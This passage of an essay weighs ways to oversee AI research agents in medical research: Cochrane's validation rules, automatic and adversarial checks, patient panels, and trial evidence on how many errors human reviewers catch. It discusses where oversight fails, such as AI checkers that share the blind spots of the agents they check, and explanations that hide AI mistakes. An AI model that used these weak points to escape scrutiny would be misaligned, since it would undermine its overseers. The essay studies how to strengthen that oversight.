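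Cochrane's position falls between full automation and expert sign-off. Ella Flemyng, its head of editorial policy and research integrity, sets out four expectations in *Right tool, right job*. Authors must remain responsible for their review, show that AI won't compromise its rigour, report how they used AI, and keep it under human oversight. They must either verify the output of any tool based on a language model or validate the tool within the review.

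Under guidance that Cochrane shared in March 2026, verification typically means a person reads all of an AI tool's output. Validation means measuring how well the tool performs within the review and using its output if it performs well enough. Supporters of automatic checks could accept validation, since people would test the tool without reading everything it produces.

Cochrane is also testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in about 15 review updates, and expected results in late 2026. It will drop a tool that finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies, or one whose results rule out the target of 95%. The human researchers in the otto-SR study found 81.7%, just above the 80% minimum. The two studies use different reviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Cochrane is holding the software to a standard that people don't always meet. Flemyng notes that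 the field has not agreed on what counts as good enough.

### Objections and replies

AI checkers miss errors too. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI to insert errors into machine-learning papers from a leading conference, each designed to undermine one of a paper's main claims. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. Across 713 test cases, the best model, GPT 5, included the right passage in its top ten 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2%. All five models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

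Supporters of automatic checks can reply that these models saw only the papers, that Luo and colleagues' auditor also did badly without logs and code, and that human reviewers miss errors too. A harder problem is that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks, as Pal and Mueller warn. Running the same model twice won't solve this. The meta-pipe system screens each study in two passes with one model, which Lin and Yeh say measures only the model's consistency. Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion, such as the eye-drop comparison, are safer in this respect.

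Another objection is that an analysis can pass every technical check even though an equally defensible one would have given a different answer. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for. The first agent found a small but statistically significant link (p = 0.0006) and the second found essentially none (p = 0.855), and re-running the code would presumably confirm both results.

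Fa and Culjak propose using agents to attack claims as well as produce them. Every finding would come with the best available attempt to refute it, and journals would ask for a runnable copy of the analysis so that a reviewer's agent could try to break it. Researchers used to skip many such tests because they took too long, but agents can run them quickly. One system, POPPER, already designs series of tests that could disprove a hypothesis. According to Fa and Culjak, it performs about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time, but so far it works only with existing data. Fa and Culjak would still treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis until someone has tested it in an experiment.

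Biological tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Fang, Zitnik and colleagues noted. An experiment on kidney cells can't show whether patients will stay off dialysis. A trial could, but it would probably take years. Ding and colleagues add that a laboratory test shows whether something happened but doesn't test the agent's explanation of why. Fa and Culjak expect agents eventually to design and run experiments in automated laboratories, which could speed up the laboratory work, but a trial would still have to wait for the disease to progress. In the meantime, the kidney team could publish the agent's result as a hypothesis.

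Finally, no automatic check can establish whether a question was worth asking. Researchers have tried scoring ideas for novelty, with limited success. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than those of human specialists. When researchers carried out such ideas in a follow-up study, the high ratings did not predict the results well. Even a reliable novelty score wouldn't show whether an idea mattered to patients.

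Supporters of automatic checks can concede this and propose that software look for errors while people decide what to study. That is reasonable, and it would put scarce human attention where software can't replace it. But the two jobs are hard to separate completely, because somebody also has to decide what the software will check. Cochrane had to choose how many missed studies it would tolerate, and the kidney team would have to choose an outcome measure and decide how large an improvement must be to count.

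## The case for sharing decisions with patients and communities

Supporters of participatory design think people with kidney disease should help decide how many extra months off dialysis would make a drug worth its side effects. Few of these supporters want patients to take over from statisticians.

Advocates of sharing decisions with patients and communities give three reasons, which are easy to confuse but would each justify a different arrangement. The first is that patients know things researchers don't. The second is that people whose bodies and data are used in research have a claim to a say in it. The third is that outsiders can hold an institution to account when its own staff won't.

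### What patients know

In conventional medical research, doctors and researchers decide which outcomes matter and which hypotheses to test. The resulting studies often differ from the ones patients want, according to *Patient-Led Research Collaborative*, an article about people with long COVID who research their own illness.

Patients may also know what the data leave out. People in the kidney project might mention that they buy painkillers such as ibuprofen without a prescription. These drugs can harm the kidneys, but hospital records often omit them, so the agent's comparison could be wrong and nobody would see it from the records. Similarly, in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, people with psychosis wanted a way for themselves, their clinicians or people they trust to report when the software's relapse alerts didn't match what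 was happening to them.

Well-meaning experts can misread a problem. Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes planners in Denver who saw that shopkeepers in a poor neighbourhood were overcharging residents, and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two groups agreed to drop the classes and set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood.

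This first argument depends on what participation achieves. If the kidney team could learn everything from a short survey that it could learn from a patient on the steering committee, the argument would support only the survey.

### A claim to a say

The moral argument for sharing decisions does not depend on patients telling researchers anything new. *Is this really Empowerment?* separates this argument from the one about quality and links it to the disability rights movement's principle of "nothing about us, without us". Beier, Schweda and Schicktanz (2019), in *Taking patient involvement seriously*, trace the moral argument to democratic politics, where participation means that people affected by a decision have some real influence over it. *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026), an essay from the University of Cape Town, applies the idea to AI in healthcare. Software that ranks patients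 for care reflects somebody's priorities, and the essay argues that no class of people is wise or virtuous enough to set those priorities for everyone else.

Consent forms satisfy only part of this claim. A patient who refuses to let the kidney team use their record protects their own privacy but does not change what the team plans to measure. Beier and colleagues add that meaningful consent is hard to obtain when researchers collect data for purposes they can't yet specify.

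How much say people should have is less clear. Someone who will take a trial drug has a stronger claim to a say than someone whose record is one of 40,000 in a dataset, and future patients who need a treatment soon have an interest too. *Exploring areas of consensus and conflict around values underpinning public involvement*, a 2014 survey of people involved in health research, found broad agreement that the public is entitled to take part. Respondents disagreed widely on whether involving the public throughout makes research more ethical.

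### Accountability from outside

A hospital that has paid for an AI research agent and promised results to a funder has more reason than its patients to overlook problems. In 2013 the UK introduced care.data, a scheme to put National Health Service patients' medical information into a central database, open to researchers and others, unless patients opted out. General practitioners and citizens objected that the health service had not consulted people properly or explained the scheme. The scheme closed in 2016, after a report by the National Data Guardian. Beier and colleagues use the case to show that broken promises of public engagement can cause a research programme to fail. It also shows that outside pressure works slowly when the people applying it have no formal role in the decision.

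The Cape Town essay gives the example of Babylon Health, a UK company with an AI symptom checker. The company's collapse in 2023 disrupted healthcare for about 2.8 million people in Rwanda. A patient panel could have asked beforehand what would happen to the service and the data if the money ran out, though it couldn't have saved the company from bankruptcy.

The three arguments support different panel designs. If the aim is to learn what patients know, good interviews might be enough. If people have a claim to a say, they need votes or vetoes, even when they have nothing unusual to report. Accountability requires members whom the hospital can't dismiss for being difficult.

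### How people with AIDS entered the drug trials

Many of these demands appear in *The Denver Principles* (1983), a one-page statement by the Advisory Committee of People with AIDS. The committee rejected the word "victims" and accepted "patients" only occasionally, because "patients" implied passivity. It called on people with AIDS to choose their own representatives, to "be involved at every level of decision-making" and to sit on the boards of organisations that provided care. It also claimed the right to refuse research without losing treatment. The statement does not cover trial design, which activists took up later in the decade.

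*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how AIDS activists gained influence over clinical trials. They first pressed the US Food and Drug Administration to approve experimental drugs faster. When they realised that there were too few drugs for faster approval to help much, they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the trials. Demonstrations of more than 1,000 people at each agency got officials' attention, but protests were poorly suited to criticising research protocols. Activists therefore learned the language of medical research, established themselves as the voice of patients, tied moral arguments to scientific ones, and took sides in existing scientific disputes.

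One dispute was about whom to admit to a trial. Some researchers wanted similar patients who took no other medicines, so that any difference between the groups would be easy to attribute to the drug. Others preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. Terry Sutton, an activist who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight, because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Activists pointed out that such strict rules could make the data less reliable, because patients lied to get into trials and secretly took other medicines once they were in.

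Patients knew this, but it did not appear in a protocol. With allies among biostatisticians and ethicists, the activists won broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission for participants to take other medicines. They also gained full voting seats on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development.

The precedent is impressive, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI-driven research. The activists had leverage because researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules. The kidney team already has its records and can run the analysis without patients' participation. Gay communities also had existing organisations, money, and many members who were doctors, scientists or other professionals. Epstein adds that some leading activists later moved back towards stricter trials because they wanted hard data on which drugs worked. This suggests that the researchers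 had good reason to want clean data.

### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's ladder ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, wrote about housing and anti-poverty programmes, but researchers now also use her ladder to judge involvement in medicine and AI.

- **No participation:** manipulation and therapy. Officials use meetings to win support for their plans or to "cure" the participants.
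- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation. Citizens may hear, be heard or give advice, but officials still decide.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Citizens negotiate as partners, then hold most of the votes, then run the programme.

An advisory board usually counts as placation. Partnership needs ground rules that neither side can change alone. Arnstein thought it worked best when citizen leaders answered to an organised community, were paid for their time and could hire and fire their own technical staff. In Philadelphia, residents who threatened to protest against a grant application won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee it proposed. Their organisation also received more than $20,000 a month and the right to review plans before they reached the city council, which kept the final veto. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities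 in the same federal programme shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents forced them to.

Arnstein called the ladder deliberately provocative and acknowledged that a real-world version might have 150 rungs. She also listed serious arguments against community control, including its cost and the risk that opportunists would take over. The ladder ranks participation by how much power people have, not by how useful their input is. A survey of 2,000 kidney patients ranks low on it, yet could reveal more about which symptoms matter than a committee on which two patients have a vote.

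### Who decides under each model

Medical research has its own versions of the rungs. The table lists five, roughly in order of power, with the kidney project as the example.

| Model | What patients do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Answer a survey about which outcomes matter | Researchers, who are free to ignore the answers |
| Advisory group | Comment regularly on the plan, the results and the draft | Researchers or hospital leaders, after hearing the advice |
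| Co-researcher | Help to write the statistical analysis plan and interpret the findings | Patients and researchers together, though the institution usually controls the money |
| Patient-led research | Choose the question and outcome, and recruit the experts they need | Patients, within limits set by funders, ethics committees and whoever holds the data |
| Community control of data | Set the terms on which anyone may use the records | The community decides on access, and researchers may still choose the methods |

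Smith, Keast and colleagues (2025), in *A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement*, used the first two models to plan a study of AI-based exercise programmes for people with long-term illnesses. Seven people attended a workshop and discussed whom to recruit and what to measure. When the researchers described a health coach who would support users, participants pointed out that many general practices don't have one. An advisory panel later commented on drafts. The researchers decided what to change, but they logged each original plan, the feedback on it, the revision and the reason. A log like this doesn't give patients a vote, but it makes their feedback harder to ignore without anyone noticing.

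Stanford Health Care has a panel of 14 patients who advise on AI tools already intended for use with patients. According to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026), the members receive basic training in AI and discuss tools in monthly focus groups. Ethicists analyse the transcripts, add the views of clinicians and developers, and make recommendations to the hospital's leaders. After a year, Mello, Nag and colleagues judged the arrangement "feasible and valuable" in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (2026), and Mello reported that it hadn't delayed assessments. They knew the panel well but weren't independent of it, since they had helped to run it or served on it.

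*Inverting the patient involvement paradigm* (Mader, Harris and colleagues, 2018) argues that ordinary involvement mostly helps researchers make a trial acceptable to its participants. Patient-led research starts earlier, with patients' own ideas about what to study. Under the last model in the table, a community that controls its data, as some Indigenous peoples seek to do, can refuse a project without taking part in the analysis. A patient-led team can run every step of the research but may still depend on a hospital for the records.

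### The *Lancet* viewpoint

In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued for some of the strongest of these powers in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*. They called human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance" and gave three connected reasons why it fails.

First, AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that no individual reviewer sees. MS Center Dresden's *SherlockMS and the Case of the Blind Watchdog*, a playful retelling of the viewpoint, recounts the viewpoint's example of a US algorithm that used past spending to estimate how much care people needed. Black patients had used fewer services for structural reasons, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A doctor reviewing one patient at a time might have found nothing odd about any score.

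Second, the usual model of oversight assumes that a neutral reviewer can represent anyone, but that reviewer can miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. If the kidney agent's predictions were poor only for older women who speak little English, its average results for women, for older people and for people who speak little English might all look acceptable. Third, clinicians lack the time and institutional support to question the software's output. The viewpoint adds that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have extremely large patient loads, a system that relies on a human always being available may even increase the risk.

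Abulibdeh and colleagues make three proposals, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people and institutions share responsibility for an injustice when they help sustain the structures that produce it.

- Clinicians should treat AI as one voice in a deliberation, which they call co-reasoning.
- Communities should own the governance of AI systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones.
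- Legal liability should shift from clinicians to institutions.

Only the second proposal shares decisions with patients. It goes well beyond Stanford's panel, which can only recommend that leaders withdraw a tool. An alternative remedy is to meet the four conditions that Duke Health lists for meaningful review. That would answer the third criticism but do less about the other two, because even a well-rested expert with full access may not think to check the results for older women who speak little English. Software could run that check on every analysis, but someone would first have to tell it which group to check.

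A viewpoint is an argued opinion, so it can't establish that a community body would catch harms that clinicians miss. The proposal also leaves unclear who counts as the community. For the kidney project, it could mean the hospital's current patients, people already on dialysis, or everyone at risk of kidney disease, and these groups may want different things. Suspending a project could protect some of them while delaying a useful drug for others.

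### Tokenism and "participation-washing"

Some supporters of participation are also among its harshest critics. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to make an exploitative or one-sided arrangement look fair. They distinguish long-term partnership from brief consultation and from unpaid work, such as when people label images to prove to a website that they aren't robots. Beier and colleagues find the same problem in medicine, where companies and researchers have described health apps as "empowerment" or "citizen science" when patients did little except enter data.

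Patients on research committees tell similar stories. In *Principles and Strategies for Interest‐Holder Engagement in Health Guideline Development*, a British woman says she lives in a "PPI cupboard" (PPI stands for patient and public involvement). She says professionals take her out when they want approval for something they have already decided, then put her back. *A Systematic Review on Patient and Public Involvement in Research* covers 21 studies on childhood communication difficulties, 14 of which limited involvement to consultation or the early phases.

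Funders can make participation more superficial. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research has required public involvement for almost two decades, and one researcher interviewed for *If the funders said to me* said they would have dressed in orange if funders had required it. *The ultimate power play in research* notes that there is little money for building relationships with patients before a grant application, so teams may recruit them late and in a hurry. This is a problem for Strange and Davis's proposal, in *Participation is the medicine for AI healthcare*, that governments and insurers use their purchasing power to promote participation, because buyers can more easily require a patient panel than ensure that anyone listens to it.

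Supporters reply that tokenism is a reason to give patients more power, and that weak arrangements can improve. Researchers interviewed for *Navigating Dynamic Power Relations in Patient Involvement* described token roles that grew into co-authorship. The reply is fair, but it works only if supporters specify in advance what real participation requires. The same condition applies to defending expert sign-off against the charge that the review is nominal.

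Keeping patients and communities involved is difficult even for sincere institutions. Sloane and colleagues point out that lasting partnerships take constant work and don't scale up the way software does. An agent could start another kidney study the day after finishing the first, and the hospital would be tempted to treat the panel's approval of the first study as covering both.

### Who speaks for patients

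Another objection is that eight people on a panel can't represent 40,000. Volunteers are often more confident and better educated than other patients, and experience on committees may widen the gap. One trial leader quoted in *A little more conversation please?* said that contributors become "less and less like the population the more engaged they become". But researchers also complain about newcomers who don't understand the process. *Whose voices?* describes this as a Catch-22, because people must be ordinary to represent a community, but ordinary people are thought unable to do so effectively.

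AIDS activists faced the same doubts. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class men. One activist later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Epstein describes a divide between "lay expert" activists, who sat on the committees, and "lay lay" activists, who didn't.

Researchers aren't always consistent when they object that patient contributors are unrepresentative. *Contributors are representative, as long as they agree* (Knowles, Walkington and colleagues, 2022) examines two patient groups in an English research partnership. When one group asked for changes, two researchers questioned whether it was representative. When an experienced panel supported researchers' plans, project reports presented its views as "the patient perspective". The study was small, with four researcher interviews and a different kind of evidence for each group, and two panel members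 helped to write it. It shows that researchers can raise the objection selectively, though the objection may still be true.

How representative patients need to be depends on why they are involved. If the aim is knowledge, a single patient who mentions ibuprofen is enough, because the team can then investigate how many others take it. The patients in Knowles and colleagues' study didn't claim to speak for everyone, and stressed how much their experiences differed. But if a panel is there to speak for others who have a claim to a say, it needs some kind of mandate. The NIH required the activists elected to its trial committees to represent all the communities affected by HIV, although gay men continued to dominate.

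In the kidney project, the people missing from the hospital's records are likely to be missing from a panel that it recruits from its clinics, even with elections and quotas. The team would have to look for them elsewhere, for example through local community groups.

### Whether lay members can judge methods

Patients on a kidney panel probably wouldn't spot the two built-in years in the drug comparison, and a unanimous vote wouldn't make the comparison valid. *How to incorporate patient and public perspectives into the design and conduct* says that lay people should carry out research only if they are appropriately trained and supervised, with attention to scientific rigour.

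Some people do acquire the training. Mark Harrington, a leading AIDS activist who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the scientific words he needed to learn, which grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first lecture to researchers, but that Harrington later became a sophisticated contributor. Few patients could put in that much work, especially while ill. A panel with its own budget could instead hire a statistician who answers to its members, as the residents in Arnstein's account hired planners.

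Training also has a drawback, because teaching people to think like researchers may weaken the lay perspective that researchers want from them. In *Epistemic justice in public involvement and engagement*, contributors describe trimming their stories to what seemed relevant to the meeting, which could remove details that nobody had thought to ask about. One solution is to involve both experienced contributors and newcomers and give them different tasks.

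Supporters can also reply that patients don't need to judge every method. *EUPATI and Patients in Medicines Research and Development* cites Kristina Staley's argument that lay and technical knowledge complement each other, because patients know what research would help them and experts know how to do it. Stanford's panel works roughly this way, using simple explanations of each tool and questions about values. Its experience with ethical questions is encouraging, but the panel hasn't tested whether patients can assess an analysis. A participatory design would therefore still need competent reviewers or good automatic checks to catch errors.

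The division of labour is harder to maintain when a choice is both technical and moral. For example, if the records don't show whether people stay well enough to work, patients could accept filtration rate as a substitute measure, ask the kidney team to collect new data, or decide the study isn't worth doing without that information.

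## How often human reviewers catch errors

Expert sign-off and participatory design both need reviewers with a high detection rate, meaning the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

The number of errors that survive a review depends on three things:

errors left = claims × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the kidney agent's report makes 200 claims, counting every figure, citation and statement about method, and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the 20 errors finds eight and misses 12. If the team deletes those eight, about 6% of the remaining claims are still wrong. Either halving the agent's error rate or raising the reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 70% would reduce the missed errors to six.

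The detection rate also depends on the workload. If the reviewer has time to check 80 of the 200 claims and catches every error among them, the rate is the same 40%. If the agent writes 2,000 claims and the reviewer's hours stay the same, the rate drops to 4%. The reviewer still finds eight errors, but 192 now remain.

If a second reviewer also finds 40% and misses errors independently of the first, about seven of the original 20 errors remain. Six such reviewers would leave fewer than one. But some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose ten of the 20 errors are slips that any reviewer catches 80% of the time, and the other ten resemble the two built-in years in the drug comparison, which none of these reviewers would notice. Each reviewer still finds 40% overall, but two of them find fewer than ten errors instead of about 13, and adding more reviewers can't raise the total above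 ten.

The formula gives a wrong page number the same weight as a wrong comparison group. It also doesn't count correct claims that a reviewer wrongly changes.

### Planted errors in medical journals

Medical journals have measured detection rates by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers mention. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Fiona Godlee and colleagues, 1998) reports a trial in which the BMJ sent 420 reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who replied mentioned two on average. Requiring some reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to the number they found. This suggests that people may not check more carefully when their name is attached, although signing a review is less risky than signing the paper itself. In a similar test at an emergency medicine journal, published by William Baxt and colleagues in 1998,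 about two-thirds of reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

A larger trial followed at the BMJ. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed reviews by 607 people, who each received the same three papers. Every paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. Individual results varied widely, with *Keep calm and carry on* giving a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so many reviewers must have found one major error or none.

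These counts may be too low, because a reviewer who has seen enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had unknowingly reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. But this can't explain all the misses, because in the larger trial the reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed the most commonly caught error, the biased assignment of patients to treatments.

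A journal reviewer who stops early does little harm, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. But the team will fix whatever errors the kidney specialist reports and carry on with the analysis, so any the specialist doesn't report will stay in it.

Reviewers don't seem to catch naturally occurring errors any more often than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. In another case, 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies, according to an editorial described in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*.

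Training reviewers has helped only a little. The BMJ trial randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that the two trained groups then found, on average, 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. The advantage had gone six months later. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise.

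In that pooled analysis, the BMJ's trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper, and untrained ones spent 109. The detection rate of about 30% therefore reflects roughly two hours of an expert's time, with access to the paper but not the data or code.

### Checking the data and code

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers who had more time and better materials. The organisers divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers already knew of errors in the papers but had not made them public.

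The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of three ways of working. Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people had to do everything through ChatGPT and agreed not to read the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Without AI | With AI help | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
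| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams with AI. A major error was one that could in theory affect a paper's claims, such as a mistake in defining a variable or merging two datasets. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people working without AI may have tried harder, while the others may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT.

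The evidence that AI help made people worse is less clear than it appears in the table. A few teams found many errors and most found few, so the averages are unstable. By another measure, teams with AI help missed only about four percentage points more of the already known errors than teams without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 103 teams missed an average of 84.6% of the known errors, which is the most sobering result for supporters of human review. The published figures imply that even the teams without AI missed about 78%. These were mostly teams of about three researchers who had the data, the code and most of a working day. However, they also had two other tasks, and every participant became a co-author regardless of how well the team did, so a team with more at stake might have searched harder.

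The AI-led results are of little use for judging current systems. The teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues already regarded the 37% reproduction rate as a lower bound on what AI could do alone. We can still learn about people from the arrangement, because it resembles nominal review. Somebody was formally in charge of each AI-led team but could see the work only through the AI's account of it.

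### Checking a machine's suggestions

The teams in that experiment were checking other people's work. A supervisor checking an AI research agent's work may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

To isolate this tendency, researchers have to show people the same mistake and change only its supposed source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment that did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggested score was always wrong, because the student either had four answers right and deserved 8 or had one right and deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other half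 that an algorithm had.

When the suggested score was too low, teachers deferred to it more if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. Their own scores were an average of 1.6 points from the correct score with the algorithm label and 1.4 points with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the error was 22% larger with the algorithm label. When the suggested score was too high, the label made no clear difference. The label's effect seemed stronger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but these group differences were uncertain.

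The suggested score affected the teachers more than its label did, and they under-corrected it whether it was attributed to a colleague or a machine. The correct score was easy to work out from the list, but their scores were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, compared with an original error of only 3 points. This suggests that a reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the agent's answer, as the endocrinologist did with the thyroid lump.

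How much people miss also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew where the mistakes were. Workers caught 82% of the figures with typos, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the definition of a valid figure, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

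Beck and colleagues also tested ways of changing people's behaviour:

- Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy did not fall.
- A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. It was only £0.75, and the workers may already have been doing their best.
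- Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make people more suspicious of the rest.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of it let more errors through and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. No group checked figures labelled as a person's work, so the experiment does not show whether people would have treated a colleague's suggestions differently.

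Agents usually explain their results, but explanations can make errors harder to catch. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students AI advice on diagnoses. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the advice were right nine times in ten, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 3.4 points. A hospital that looked only at this average would conclude that explanations had improved oversight, even though they had made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

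Human reviewers sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Information about the case that the AI lacked did improve it. The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, which is the same mistake as assuming that two reviewers miss errors independently. If the same unclear image misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

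In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) again found that people gave AI predictions too little weight. They also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore distrust an agent in general and still fail to check its most confident claims carefully. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would do little to change this.

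### Human and AI reviewers compared

A fair test of human reviewers has to compare them with the software that might replace them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 82 papers, 14 of them in the health sciences, from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the journals' own reviews, and reviews by three AI models, into 2,960 criticisms. Then 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism, judging whether each was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

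GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Most of the incorrect criticisms occurred because the model lacked information about a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in a long paper, or exaggerated a minor problem.

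The comparison somewhat favours the models because the researchers told each AI reviewer to list at most five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, including small requests that scientists would rate as unimportant. The study also cannot give a detection rate for either side, because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. Even a reviewer who made excellent criticisms could have missed a flaw that invalidates the paper.

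The study is more useful for deciding whether to add a second reviewer. Two AI reviewers of the same paper shared 21% of their criticisms, while two human reviewers shared only 3%. A second person's criticisms are therefore more likely to be new than a second model's. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike any that a human raised, so pairing a person with a model may work better than using two models.

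But the low overlap between human reviewers also means that each one probably notices only a small part of a paper's problems. Some of the difference will be taste, since reviewers also ask for improvements that don't correct errors. On another of the study's measures, a second human reviewer raised about 26% of the first one's points, and an AI reviewer raised 27%.

### What carries over to medical research

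The BMJ trials are closest to the kidney project in subject matter, but their reviewers had no access to the code. The social science teams did have the code, and the errors they missed, such as merging two files incorrectly or dropping the wrong people from a sample, also occur in work with hospital records. A kidney analysis requires clinical knowledge as well, so reviewers have more ways to miss an error.

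The online workers were amateurs who spent about a minute on each table, and a specialist would do better than 31% on errors that require understanding. But specialists, too, will probably find slips in the numbers easier to spot than a flawed comparison. Software can already find many of these slips, so a hospital that asks its specialist to check every figure is using expert time where it adds the least.

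The exact percentages are less likely to carry over. Most of these reviewers had little to lose by missing an error, whereas a specialist responsible for the kidney study could face a retraction. An agent's mistakes may also differ from the ones researchers plant. They can appear in fluent text and tidy code, which lack the sloppiness that makes a reader suspicious of a colleague's work.

Defenders of sign-off can fairly say that none of these experiments met all the conditions for meaningful review. Testing their position would require a trial in which some reviewers meet those conditions. Researchers could have an agent run several dozen analyses of patient records, then plant errors in half of them, from swapped digits to a comparison like the one with the two built-in years. An independent team would reanalyse a sample from scratch to find the agent's own errors, which reviewers might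 be better or worse at catching than the planted ones.

The organisers would then randomly assign qualified reviewers to different conditions. Some would receive only the finished report, while others would also receive the run log and code, which helped Luo and colleagues' AI auditor. Reviewers would have either two hours or two days, and would work alone, with a colleague from another field or with an AI checker. To measure automation bias, the organisers would tell half the reviewers that a colleague had done the analysis.

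The trial would need to record false alarms and hours spent as well as errors found, and to report serious errors separately. Distinguishing a detection rate of 30% from one of 45% takes about 160 chances to catch an error in each group, and somewhat more because some reviewers are consistently more careful than others. With eight planted errors per reviewer, a few dozen people in each group would probably be enough.

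If reviewers with two days, the full log and a colleague's help caught 80% of the serious errors, the low figures from journals would mostly be due to poor working conditions, and hospitals would know what good review requires. If they caught only a third, better working conditions would not be enough to justify relying on them.

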